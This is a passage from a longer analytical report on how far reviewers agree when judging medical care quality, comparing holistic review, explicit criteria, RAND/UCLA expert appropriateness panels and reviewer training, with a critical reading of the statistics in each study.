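| Nurses and other clinical staff | 0.46 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.37, 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.27, 0.69, 0.70, 0.86 |
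| Non-clinical audit staff | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.33, 0.69 |

The doctors' pooled figure of 0.88 is misleading because pooling gives more weight to estimates with a small statistical error, and an ICC close to 1 has a very small one. The pair of doctors with an ICC of 0.96 therefore has the most influence on the pooled figure, although they had only 14 records in common. The other three groups, with 108 records between them, all had ICCs of about 0.65. The same weighting inflates the doctors' holistic figure, which depends mostly on the group at 0.67.

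In the nine groups with figures for both methods, the median ICC was 0.33 for holistic review and 0.65 for explicit criteria. At those medians, a reliability of 0.8 would take nine holistic reviews or three reviews with criteria. Reviewers agreed more when using the criteria in six groups and slightly or somewhat less in three. The gains were largest where agreement had been poor under holistic review, and the two groups that had reached 0.67 and 0.74 did not improve. Some of this pattern is probably due to chance, since extreme figures from a dozen or so records tend to be less extreme on a second measurement.

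Hutchinson and colleagues converted each reviewer's holistic scores to ranks before calculating the ICC, but not the criterion scores. This removed differences in severity from the holistic scores only, which biases the comparison towards holistic review. However, reviewers always used the criteria second, when they already knew where to find things in the record, which biases it towards the criteria.

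Even on such factual items, agreement was well below 1. The reviewers left only about 1.5 boxes blank per record, but they could still fill in a box wrongly. Most patients also received similar care by these criteria, so small errors had a large effect on the ICC. The scores had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so with an ICC of 0.65 and about 32 scored items, two reviewers of the same record would differ by only about two items on average. Hutchinson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an ICC below 0.75 might be unsatisfactory for explicit criteria, and most of their groups were below that.

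### Whether the two methods rank care alike

The average scores from the two methods were close. Doctors gave 79% on the criteria and 77% on the holistic scale, and audit staff gave 75% and 79%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nurses and other clinical staff gave 78% and 71%, a statistically significant difference. Hutchinson and colleagues take the results for doctors and audit staff as evidence that the methods agree.

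That conclusion doesn't follow. Two methods can have the same average and still rank the patients in completely different orders, and 7.7 on a ten-point scale need not correspond to meeting 77% of a list. The plots of individual scores, which are more informative, show that the holistic score tended to be the lower of the two when the combined scores indicated poor care and the higher when they indicated good care. Reviewers' own judgement evidently produced a sharper distinction between good and bad care than the list.

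Doctors, nurses and audit staff also seem to have judged different things. Holistic ICCs for overall care were 0.43 between doctors and nurses and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. For initial management, the ICC was 0.70 among doctors but only 0.03 between doctors and audit staff. Their comments help explain the low agreement, because doctors wrote mainly about diagnosis and treatment, nurses about observations, the timing of medicines and discharge planning, and audit staff often just listed what had happened. The researchers calculated agreement across staff types only for the holistic scores, so the study does not show that a nurse and a doctor would reach the same total on the criteria.

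Having nurses apply the explicit criteria could save money more than time. A criterion-based review of a COPD record took a nurse about 15 minutes and cost £5.57 on average, while a doctor's review took about 20 minutes and cost £9.16. Doctors took about as long with the holistic method.

### Nurses with criteria and physicians without

*Discrepancies between explicit and implicit review* (Weingart, Davis and colleagues, 2002) compared nurses who used explicit criteria with physicians who judged the same records implicitly, in a sample of 1,025 elderly Medicare patients in the United States. The nurses and physicians agreed moderately on whether medical patients had complications and only fairly well on whether surgical patients did. Their agreement on the quality of care was little better than chance.

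Nurses and physicians each found problems that the other group did not. Nurses confirmed a complication where physicians did not in 30% of cases in which a surgical wound had to be reopened. Physicians were more likely than nurses to pick up some medication-related complications, though the difference was at most 14% of cases. Nurses found a quality problem where physicians did not in 52% of cases of falls and hip fractures among surgical patients in hospital, and physicians found one where nurses did not in 31% of cases of bleeding after a procedure.

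Because the nurses had criteria and the physicians did not, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the profession. When the physicians disagreed with the nurses, they usually thought that the problem was unavoidable, was a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care, had been present on admission, or had done no harm. A list of criteria can include exceptions for unavoidable problems and those present on admission. But a reviewer who excuses a lapse because the patient came to no harm is judging the decision by its outcome.

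### How strict the list is

The share of patients judged to have received adequate care can depend more on the review method than on the care. In a 1973 study by Brook and Appel, the share was 2% when reviewers applied explicit criteria to the process of care, and 63% when they judged, without explicit criteria, whether better care could have improved the outcome. In *Quality of Health Care*, Brook and two colleagues argue that there are good reasons to think the lower figure is correct. If the criteria are right, meeting each one could have benefited the patient, even if the harm from missing it takes years to appear. A patient with badly controlled diabetes may not lose their sight or a leg for 10 or 20 years, so a reviewer who looks for harm today will find the care adequate.

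This is another reason not to judge care by its outcome, but it is weaker support for the figure of 2%. The two methods differ in what they assess as well as in whether the standards are explicit, so the gap of 61 points does not measure the effect of explicitness. The result of any list also depends on how many items a patient's care has to meet. If care must meet all 20 independent items on a list to count as adequate, and doctors carry out each item 82% of the time, the care of only 2% of patients will qualify.

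*Physician Preference for Criteria Mapping in Medical Care Evaluation* (Greenfield, Kaplan and colleagues, 1978) compared three sets of criteria on the records of 66 women with a possible urinary tract infection. A medical society had written a list of 40 items for every patient, and the clinic's staff had written a list of seven. The third set was a "criteria map" with 97 items, of which an average of five applied to any one patient. Pregnancy, diabetes or an earlier infection, for example, added items. Care that met fewer than 60% of the applicable items counted as inadequate.

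| Criteria | Patients with inadequate care |
|---|---|
| 40 items for everyone | 66 of 66 |
| 7 items for everyone | 27 of 66 |
| Criteria map | 15 of 66 |

One patient had pain over the bladder and white cells in her urine, and took an appropriate antibiotic for ten days. The laboratory culture then showed too few bacteria to count as positive. Her care failed on the short list, partly because nobody ordered another urine test. It passed on the map, which did not require another test for a woman with a negative culture and no earlier infections. Ten physicians who had not helped to write the criteria reviewed this and the other cases where the short list and the map disagreed. In 12 cases, at least seven of them preferred the same rating, and in 11 of those it was the map's. Most of these 11 patients had complications or unusual symptoms, so writing conditions into the criteria made the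 ratings more valid in the physicians' view.

Greenfield and colleagues reported that the short list and the map disagreed on 23 of the 66 cases. That figure can't be exactly right, because one method failed 27 cases and the other 15, so the number of disagreements must be even. It still implies a kappa of roughly 0.2, which is no better than the agreement between physicians who judge freely. Two people who use the same list may agree almost perfectly, but some of the disagreement it removes can reappear between the people who write lists.

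### Evidence that the scores measure quality

*A method of developing and weighting explicit process of care criteria* (1994), an earlier paper from Carol Ashton's group, holds that criteria must represent accepted standards of practice and that researchers must also compare the scores with something external. In *An empirical assessment of the validity of explicit and implicit process-of-care criteria* (1999), Ashton, Kuykendall and colleagues made such a comparison for about 2,500 patients at 12 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They scored each hospital stay with equally weighted explicit criteria, with explicit criteria weighted by importance, and with structured implicit review.

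The three methods ranked patients similarly, which suggests that the weights made little difference. The averages in the English study could not show whether the rankings were similar. Patients who returned to hospital unexpectedly within 14 days generally had lower scores for their first stay. The difference was significant on the explicit criteria for readiness for discharge in heart failure and diabetes, and for the admission work-up in lung disease. It was significant on the implicit scores only in diabetes. Ashton and colleagues conclude that both approaches are valid but prefer explicit criteria because they were more reliable.

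The higher reliability could explain why the explicit scores predicted readmission better. Random error weakens a score's correlation with any other measure, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability. With the median ICCs from the English hospitals, that factor is 0.81 for explicit criteria and 0.57 for free judgement. Even if both methods measured quality equally well, the explicit scores would show a correlation about 1.4 times as strong. The stronger correlation is a practical reason to use explicit criteria for comparing groups of patients, but it doesn't show that the listed items measure quality better.

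Evidence from death rates also favours well-made criteria. *Quality of Health Care* describes a national study that applied branching criteria, much like a criteria map, to the care of 11,250 patients at 297 American hospitals. After adjustment for how ill patients were, hospitals in the lowest quarter on these criteria had five or six more deaths per 100 admissions than those in the top quarter. Teaching hospitals ranked first, other urban hospitals second and rural hospitals last on explicit criteria, implicit review and adjusted death rates alike.

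The smaller English study had less consistent results. Among COPD patients, doctors' holistic scores averaged 8.6 at low-mortality hospitals and 7.2 at high-mortality ones, but the criterion scores were almost the same. Among heart failure patients, the doctors' criterion scores were higher at the low-mortality hospitals (78% against 71%), but their holistic scores were slightly lower. Since reviewers assessed only their own hospitals, a few harsh or lenient doctors could have produced either difference in holistic scores.

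### Errors that no item names

A list can only cover the failures its writers thought of. In the opening example, reviewers A and B would agree on a score of 67% partly because the list left out things they might have disagreed on. Rubrics for AI answers can have the same gap.

The loss of coverage matters most if serious failures tend to be unusual. Hutchinson and colleagues examined more than 100 reviews of care that reviewers had called unsatisfactory and found few distinct adverse events. More often, small shortcomings throughout the admission together put the patient at risk. Sometimes a new team took over, noticed a missed diagnosis and corrected it, so the reviewer called the care satisfactory overall. A list that counts each item separately does not record how lapses combine or how staff recover from them. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite a study of stroke care at eight English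 hospitals in which orders not to resuscitate turned out to affect death rates. The researchers thought that only expert reviewers reading freely would have noticed this.

Adding items can improve a list's coverage, but every patient's care failed the 40-item list for urinary infections. Good scores on one list are also weak evidence of good care in areas the list does not cover. *Quality of Health Care* reports that hospitals that treated heart attacks well also tended to treat heart failure and pneumonia well, but the correlations were weak. In a study of prenatal care, good performance on screening was not closely associated with good follow-up of abnormal results.

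Hutchinson and colleagues recommend using both methods. In some American programmes that do this, nurses apply criteria to every record and physicians then judge the ones that fail. This saves physicians' time, but a physician who knows that a record has failed may judge it more harshly. Physicians also never see the records that pass, as in the Harvard study.

### What free judgement gets wrong

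Free judgement covers everything in the record, including how the patient fared. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested how much the outcome affects reviewers' judgements. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random among 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who judged whether the care was appropriate.

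The anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the same care substandard when the injury was severe. Because the care was identical, worse care cannot explain the difference, as it could in a comparison of patients who died with patients who lived. The finding raised a problem for the researchers' own project on closed malpractice claims. That project relied on independent reviewers to assess how far substandard care contributed to injuries, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

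Measuring agreement would not have exposed the bias. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate (p < 0.0001). The p-value does not measure how closely they agreed or identify the cause. Some of the agreement could have come from a shared reaction to severe injuries.

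Suppose half the patients in a set of records died for reasons unrelated to their care. The reviewers cannot tell good care from bad, but each rates care as poor for a random 60% of the patients who died and a random 20% of those who survived. Kappa between any two reviewers is 0.17. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating of 20 such reviewers has a reliability of 0.8, the usual target for a decision about an individual case, but that average reflects only whether the patient died.

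Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey's participants thought that outcomes should not affect their ratings of a decision, but the outcomes affected the ratings anyway. This may be partly because a bad result makes the arguments against a decision more prominent. A reviewer who knows that the man with COPD died will notice the blood gases that nobody acted on, and may not give much thought to the team's reasons for waiting.

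Explicit criteria partly protect against the influence of the outcome, because the answer to "Did the patient have an X-ray?" is the same whether or not the patient died. But a reviewer may still search harder for a missing report if the patient lived, or be slower to accept "not appropriate" as a reason for withholding ventilation if the patient died. Criteria also introduce a shared error, since everyone who uses a list overlooks whatever it leaves out. Other physicians can spot these omissions by reading the list, whereas it took an experiment with altered cases to reveal how far the anaesthesiologists' judgements depended on the outcome.

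## Expert panels that rate appropriateness in advance

Explicit criteria help reviewers agree, but different authors can write quite different criteria. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method is an attempt to write them more carefully. A panel of experts follows a fixed procedure to rate the appropriateness of care for hundreds of imaginary patients, and reviewers later match real patients to these ratings.

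Investigators at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the method in the mid-1980s, when doctors in some regions performed certain procedures far more often than doctors in others. According to Shekelle's editorial *Appropriateness criteria* (2008), one hypothesis was that any rate above the lowest represented overuse. The investigators hoped to test this by using published research to identify which patients each procedure suited. They examined the literature on six procedures and concluded that it did not cover most types of patient, so clinical judgement would have to fill the gaps.

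### From the literature to a rating

Under the RAND/UCLA method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a research team applies this definition. The team first reviews the evidence, including weaker studies where there are no randomised trials. The review takes at least six months of work if no earlier one exists.

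Clinicians write a list of scenarios that combine symptoms, medical history and test results. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. Each scenario should be narrow enough that the same answer applies to every patient in it, and no patient should fit more than one scenario.

One of their examples concerns coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or angioplasty, which widens an artery from inside. The patient has severe angina despite the best drug treatment, and disease in two coronary arteries but not in the upper part of the left anterior descending artery. The heart's main chamber pumps out 30% to 50% of its blood with each beat, the stress test is very positive, and the risk of surgery is low to moderate.

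The panel usually has nine members from several specialties, often nominated by medical societies. Each member works alone at home and rates every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the member can't judge.

The panellists then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each receives a sheet showing the spread of the panel's ratings, with their own ratings marked. They discuss the scenarios on which their ratings differed widely, then individually rate every scenario again. The moderator does not push them towards a consensus.

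The discussion is meant to remove misunderstandings but preserve real differences of opinion. For example, if a scenario specifies "mild angina" and the definition covers two grades of severity, some panellists may have pictured one grade and some the other. The panel can then split the scenario in two. If surgeons and cardiologists still disagree about angioplasty when they have the same patient in mind, their ratings should reflect that.

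### Nine ratings for one scenario

Suppose the panel's second ratings of bypass surgery for the patient with severe angina are 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is the fifth rating, a 7. A median of 7 to 9 normally means a procedure is rated appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 1 to 3 inappropriate, but if the panel disagrees, the procedure is rated uncertain whatever the median. By the usual definition, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. Here three members rated surgery 1 to 3 and five rated it 7 to 9, so it is rated uncertain for this patient.

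The label "uncertain" doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. It covers scenarios that all nine panellists rate 5 because they agree the benefits and harms are balanced, as well as scenarios that split the panel between enthusiasts and sceptics.

If the panellist who gave a 3 had given a 4, the median would still be 7, but only two ratings would be at the bottom and surgery would be classified as "appropriate". Such borderline cases occurred in a Spanish panel on coronary revascularisation, which found 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios. Fitch and colleagues report that most of these would have been classified differently if one or two panellists had changed their ratings slightly. The panel met again and changed some classifications, almost always towards "appropriate".

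The usual definition works best for panels whose size is a multiple of three, so a group in Madrid developed one for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and finds disagreement if

distance > 2.35 + 1.5 × (how far the midpoint of the two percentiles is from 5)

For the nine ratings above, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the distance between them is 3.8. Their midpoint is 5.7, which gives a threshold of 3.4. The distance exceeds the threshold, so the panel disagrees. If the 3 were a 4, the distance would fall to 3.2 and the threshold would rise to 3.85, so the panel would not disagree.

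The two definitions give the same result here but can differ when opinions are split near a boundary. In one of Fitch and colleagues' examples, six of 12 panellists gave ratings of 1 to 3, four gave a 6 and two gave a 7 or 8. This split counts as disagreement under the newer definition but not under the older one, which requires at least four ratings of 7 or more on a panel of 12.

Panels can also rate whether an appropriate procedure is necessary, meaning that it would be improper not to offer it. Researchers can then measure overuse (performing inappropriate procedures) and underuse (failing to provide necessary ones).

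### Agreement before and after the meeting

Panellists agree more in their second ratings than in their first. Park, Fink, Brook and colleagues (1986) generally found this for three panels that rated six procedures. Even after the meetings, and leaving out one unusual procedure, the panellists agreed on only 42% to 56% of scenarios and disagreed on 11% to 29%. The rest met neither definition. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch panel through two rounds on 1,126 scenarios for coronary procedures. Agreement rose in the second round. Most classifications stayed the same, but many moved from equivocal to definite.

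Clearer definitions and shared knowledge of the evidence would produce this change, but so would a tendency to follow the majority. Once the panellists have seen and argued about one another's ratings, their second ratings are no longer independent. Better agreement within the panel therefore doesn't show that nine other experts would have reached the same result.

### Three panels rating the same scenarios

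Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this by convening three panels of nine for coronary revascularisation and three for hysterectomy. They chose members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialty societies. Each coronary panel had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who performed angioplasty, one cardiologist who did not, and two primary care practitioners. The three panels for each procedure worked separately on the same scenarios.

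In 94% to 96% of scenarios, the three coronary panels agreed with one another on whether revascularisation was inappropriate. But when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had had the procedures, the proportion classed as inappropriate was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%.

High agreement is compatible with a twofold difference because the panels rated few scenarios inappropriate. Suppose one panel calls 40 of 1,000 scenarios inappropriate and another calls 80 inappropriate, with 35 in common. They disagree on 50 scenarios, so raw agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.56. But if patients are spread evenly over the scenarios, the second panel's criteria will flag twice as many patients as the first's.

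*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) later used the same three panels' results to estimate the method's accuracy. The estimates had to be statistical because nobody knows which scenarios are truly inappropriate. They covered how often a panel detects a truly inappropriate or necessary procedure (sensitivity) and how often it correctly recognizes one that is not (specificity).

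| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of coronary revascularisation | 94–96% | 0.52 | 68% | 99% |
| Overuse of hysterectomy | 70–88% | 0.51 | 89% | 86% |
| Underuse of coronary revascularisation | 92–93% | 0.83 | 94% | 97% |

If panels make their mistakes independently, the figures in each row are consistent with about 6% of coronary scenarios being truly inappropriate, about 30% of hysterectomy scenarios being truly inappropriate, and about 35% of coronary scenarios being truly necessary. The kappas for overuse are almost identical, but the panels make different errors. A coronary panel misses about a third of the inappropriate scenarios but rarely rates other scenarios as inappropriate. A hysterectomy panel misses few but wrongly rates one in seven of the others as inappropriate, and would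 report about 36% of scenarios as inappropriate when the true figure is 30%. This matches Shekelle's conclusion that earlier studies had overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated that of coronary revascularisation. Earlier estimates of coronary underuse needed no correction.

Most of the gap between the coronary kappas of 0.83 and 0.52 also comes from rarity. If panels judged necessity just as accurately but the procedure was necessary in only 6% of scenarios, kappa would be about 0.60. Lower sensitivity to overuse would account for the rest.

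Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is more reliable where the evidence is stronger, as it was for coronary revascularisation. Raw agreement supports this, but the kappas for overuse do not, and both measures depend on how common inappropriate scenarios were. The comparison covers only two procedures, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, a review of 37 studies by Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), gives kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between panels. This adds little independent support because the range covers the same two operations and its ends match the coronary figures from 1998. The review also reports test-retest kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for joint replacement, bypass surgery and an operation on the neck arteries. Some of the difference between panels may therefore be inconsistency that would appear even if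 the same panel repeated its ratings.

### Who is on the panel, and whether they meet

Shekelle and colleagues gave their panels the same mix of specialties, which probably made them agree more than panels usually would. Fitch and colleagues report that panellists who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by physicians in related specialties and then primary care physicians.

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of ophthalmologists, a mixed panel that met, and a mixed panel that worked by mail. The panels rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers then matched 1,020 patients to those scenarios.

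| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel that met | Mixed panel by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rated inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Patients with inappropriate surgery | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Patients with uncertain surgery | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Patients with appropriate surgery | 92% | 92% | 70% |

The weighted kappa for the scenarios was 0.53. Two panels each found surgery appropriate for 92% of patients, but one would have criticised about one operation in the sample and the other about 19.

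The 1,020 patients fitted only 259 of the scenarios, so whether the panels agreed on the other 91% made no difference to how any patient was classified. Disagreement over one common scenario, however, could have affected dozens of patients. Agreement across a list of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to agreement about patients, even before considering how rare inappropriate care is.

*Appropriateness of surgery for sciatica* found a similar gap between an American and a Swiss panel. The panels disagreed outright on only two of 720 scenarios, but the Swiss panel rated surgery appropriate in 11% of all scenarios and the American panel in 3%. When the researchers matched the scenarios to two series of real patients, kappa between the panels was only 0.46 in one series and 0.30 in the other.

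The mail panel in the cataract study rated surgery uncertain far more often than the other two. That could be because its members never met to clear up misunderstandings, or because they were different people. Washington and colleagues (2003) found a smaller effect when they compared a mail-only panel with three conventional panels for both coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy. Kappa between the two methods was 0.57 for coronary overuse, 0.70 for hysterectomy overuse and 0.76 for coronary underuse, about as high as kappa between panels that met. Only three of 636 hysterectomy cases, and no coronary cases, were rated appropriate by one method and inappropriate by the other. Meeting may improve agreement within a panel without making its conclusions much easier to reproduce.

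### Matching a patient to a scenario

Once a panel has set the standard, a reviewer has to read each patient's record and match it to the right scenario. Agreement between reviewers at this step is separate from agreement between panels on the standard, and either can be high when the other is low.

In *Measuring the Clinical Appropriateness of the Use of a Procedure*, Kahn, Kosecoff and colleagues (1991) used 81 records to examine the matching of patients to scenarios for endoscopy of the upper digestive tract. When two people independently extracted information from some of the records, they agreed on 99% of items. A Spanish coronary study reduced more than 200 pieces of information per patient to the 12 variables that determined the scenario. If two reviewers had a 99% chance of agreeing on each of those 12 variables, independently of the others, they would put about 89% of patients in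 the same scenario.

The patients in the endoscopy study also fitted an average of 2.2 scenarios each, although in principle a patient should fit only one. If a patient's scenarios have different ratings, the verdict depends on which rating the researchers use. They can adopt a rule, such as always taking the most favourable rating, but the choice of rule will affect the measured rate of overuse.

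Some records do not contain enough information for any reviewer to make the match. Fitch and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which researchers could not use patients' notes to classify them for slipped-disc surgery. In the Spanish study, the researchers classified the great majority of patients but sometimes had to assume missing data, always in favour of appropriateness.

Extra reviewers can correct errors in matching but not a mistake in the panel's standard. Measuring how much the standard affects the results requires a second panel. *Appropriateness criteria* describes a study of 9,356 patients with suspected angina in which two panels independently rated the appropriateness of coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Underuse was 57% by one panel's criteria and 71% by the other's, and kappa was 0.58.

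### Why a rating should not decide a patient's treatment

Shekelle and colleagues conclude that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not be used alone to direct the care of individual patients. If researchers apply one panel's criteria to two similar hospitals, the panel's leniency affects both rates in much the same way, so the comparison can still be fair. For a single patient, however, the rating can depend on which panel wrote the criteria. In the coronary data, when one panel rates revascularisation inappropriate, another would agree only a little over half the time.

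The ratings also assume an average patient treated by an average physician in an average hospital. A particular patient may have another illness that the scenario omits, or may be unwilling to accept the risk of surgery, and the local surgeons may be unusually good or bad. The criteria can also go out of date. A hysterectomy may be rated "inappropriate" only because the doctor has not yet done a test or tried a drug, and the patient may still need the operation later.

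*Appropriateness criteria* argues for giving the ratings a larger role because cardiologists already rely on tests with similar reliability. For example, one estimate of kappa for reading a coronary angiogram is 0.53. The editorial recommends treating the panel's classification as the default and asking doctors who depart from it to record their reason. This seems compatible with the 1998 warning, because the doctor still makes the decision.

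Some evidence suggests that the ratings are valid as well as reproducible. In 1984, when only one randomised trial of surgery on the neck arteries existed, a panel rated how appropriate the operation was in various scenarios. Six later trials confirmed its ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations performed, and the ratings for the rest remained untested.

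In a study of 671 patients who met a panel's criteria for coronary revascularisation, 16.7% of those treated only with drugs died within a year, compared with 9.7% of those who had bypass surgery. But the study was not randomised, so the patients who did not have surgery may have been sicker in ways the researchers could not measure. Among patients who met the criteria for angioplasty, those who had it survived no better than those who did not.

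### Recent use and revision

American professional societies wrote their own criteria for coronary revascularisation, and many practices adopted them. Sattur and Brener use the subtitle "From Mandatory to Forgotten" to sum up the criteria's later history in *The Evolution of Coronary Revascularization Appropriateness Use Criteria*.

Researchers still use the method elsewhere. *ESSKA consensus initiative* (2023) describes how a European orthopaedic society uses it to make recommendations for specific types of patient, including those who need repeat knee ligament surgery. In *A multidisciplinary Delphi consensus to define evidence-based quality indicators* (2024), the panel rated 42 candidate indicators of good care for diabetic foot ulcers, rather than imaginary patients. Used this way, the method produces explicit criteria that reviewers can check against a record.

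Some teams have also changed the rules. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* (2021) describes a panel of 14 people, including patients, who met by video and could answer "Don't know", which avoids using a 5 for two different opinions. The panel also had to agree before a recommendation counted as appropriate, whereas the usual rule requires only that the panel not disagree. For a panel of nine, agreement means that at most two ratings fall outside the third of the scale containing the median. If the sceptic in the angina example had given a 4 instead of a 3, surgery would have become appropriate under the usual rule but remained uncertain under this one, because four ratings would have been below 7.

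*Development of a Metric to Detect and Decrease Low-Value Prescribing* (2022) instead used the newer percentile definition in an online panel and treated the absence of disagreement as agreement. Under that rule, the nine revised ratings would count as agreement. So two panels with identical opinions can produce different standards if their organisers choose different rules.

Online panels are now common enough that *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* (2022) offers preliminary recommendations for them. Because they don't require travel or a two-day meeting, it should be cheaper to convene a second panel and test how much a standard depends on who wrote it. The same test would be equally useful for the rubrics that experts write to score AI answers.

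## Training, discussion and additional reviewers

A hospital that has chosen a form or a list of criteria can still try to make judgements more reliable by training its reviewers, having them discuss the cases they disagree on, or averaging the opinions of more reviewers.

### What training can change

Training can teach reviewers what the points on a scale mean, which should bring harsh and lenient reviewers closer together. During training, they can also practise on the same cases until they weigh the facts alike, which would reduce reviewer-by-case interaction. This interaction is probably the bigger problem, because differences in reviewers' harshness explained little of the disagreement about preventable deaths.

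Researchers usually train all their reviewers before a study starts, so they seldom compare training with no training. The low agreement figures in earlier sections therefore mostly describe reviewers who had already had some training. In the studies of preventable deaths that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reviewed in 2019, reviewers were trained for one to three days. The 30 physicians in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had standardised training similar to that of the Harvard study, but one classified 7% of the 319 cases as adverse events and another classified 68% of them that way. The median kappa between two physicians was 0.26.

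*Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports a rare randomised comparison from research funding. Some of 75 public health professors watched an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals. All the professors then matched four short descriptions to points on the scale. For example, a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness should get a 5. Those who had seen the video chose the right number 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. The ICC was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Professors who had sat on review panels (19 panels on average) thought they knew the scale better than the novices did, but they were no more accurate.

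The participants in this experiment did not read proposals, and Sattler and colleagues call their result a best case. With only four descriptions, the confidence intervals for the two ICCs overlap widely. Still, it seems that experienced reviewers may not know the scale they use and can learn it in minutes. Learning the scale would have helped the reviewer who gave the man with COPD a 3 where the written definitions pointed to a 1, but not two physicians deciding whether the team should have referred him to intensive care earlier.

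The German pension insurers tried a more ambitious approach, a three-day course for physicians who check reports on people claiming a disability pension (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018, *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*). The course begins with the purpose of the reviews and the contents of the manual. The physicians then spend most of the time practising in groups of up to 12, where each physician rates real reports, compares ratings with the others and discusses each item until the group agrees. Afterwards they rate three more reports alone.

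Twenty-six newly trained physicians agreed 60% of the time on the overall question of whether a report's reasoning was coherent (kappa 0.39). The comparison group, 19 physicians who had tested the manual earlier after a looser two-day course, agreed about 40% of the time (kappa 0.12).

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and the two groups had rated different reports. Agreement in the newly trained group ranged from 42% to 79% across reports, a wider gap than the one between the groups. The 19 physicians also seem to have agreed better on the 20 reports in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. That study used a different statistic, but its result suggests that the kappa of 0.12 was low largely because three reports were difficult to rate.

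Strahl and colleagues point to a problem that training reviewers cannot solve. German rules classify claimants by how many hours a day they could work, and examining physicians may decide this partly by rule of thumb. If the report does not explain how the physician converted the claimant's limitations into a number of hours, the reviewers have to guess.

Comparisons across studies show small gains from training at best. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found pooled kappas for adverse events of 0.53 in studies with less than a day of training, 0.56 with one day and 0.57 with more. The groups of five or fewer reviewers, which agreed best, had a median of only six hours' training. These comparisons are not experiments, and researchers may give more training where the task is harder. *Reducing interrater variability and improving health care* (Tuijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2012) pooled 57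 studies that measured agreement among health professionals before and after an intervention. Agreement rose by an average of 0.09 with training, 0.13 with a better instrument and 0.10 with both. If training raised Goldman's mean kappa of 0.31 to 0.40, a single review would still be far from adequate, but a hospital would need six reviews instead of nine to reach a reliability of 0.8.

### Why two Australian reviewers agreed so well

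One recent tool has produced much higher kappas. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, Ey, Kollias and colleagues (2024) developed the tool to identify non-technical errors in the care of surgical patients who had died. These are failures of communication and teamwork, decision-making, situational awareness or leadership, rather than surgical technique. Two reviewers assessed 412 deaths from 2012, and two assessed about 430 from 2019. Kappa for whether there had been such an error was 0.83 in the first pilot and 0.89 in the second. For the four types of error, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.92.

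The reviewers had an easier task than most. They worked from summaries in a national audit, not from the patients' records, and the researchers included only deaths in which an independent surgeon had already flagged an area of concern or an adverse event. The surgeon had therefore already decided that the staff should have acted differently, which is what reviewers usually disagree about. The reviewers had to say whether the criticism concerned a non-technical error and, if so, which type. They answered yes or no instead of rating the care on a scale. Errors were also common (in 285 of the first 412 deaths, both reviewers found an error), so rarity did not lower kappa.

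Even so, reviewers could find it hard to decide on the type of error. Ey and colleagues give the example of a junior doctor who mistakes necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that needs urgent surgery, for a milder skin infection, and so does not call the consultant. One reviewer might record only a failure of situational awareness, and another might add a failure of communication. Kappa for agreement on the whole classification was 0.64 in the first pilot and 0.69 in the second.

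Between the pilots, the researchers added 50 examples of errors to the tool and a rule for separating an initial error from those that follow from it. Most of the kappas rose, but kappa for situational awareness fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The second pilot also had a different second reviewer and covered different deaths, so the effect of the examples can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

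The kappas also come from only two pairs of reviewers, all with similar training in non-technical skills, and Ey was in both pairs. Two surgeons from other hospitals might agree with each other just as well and still classify the same deaths differently than these reviewers did.

### Discussion within a pair and agreement between pairs

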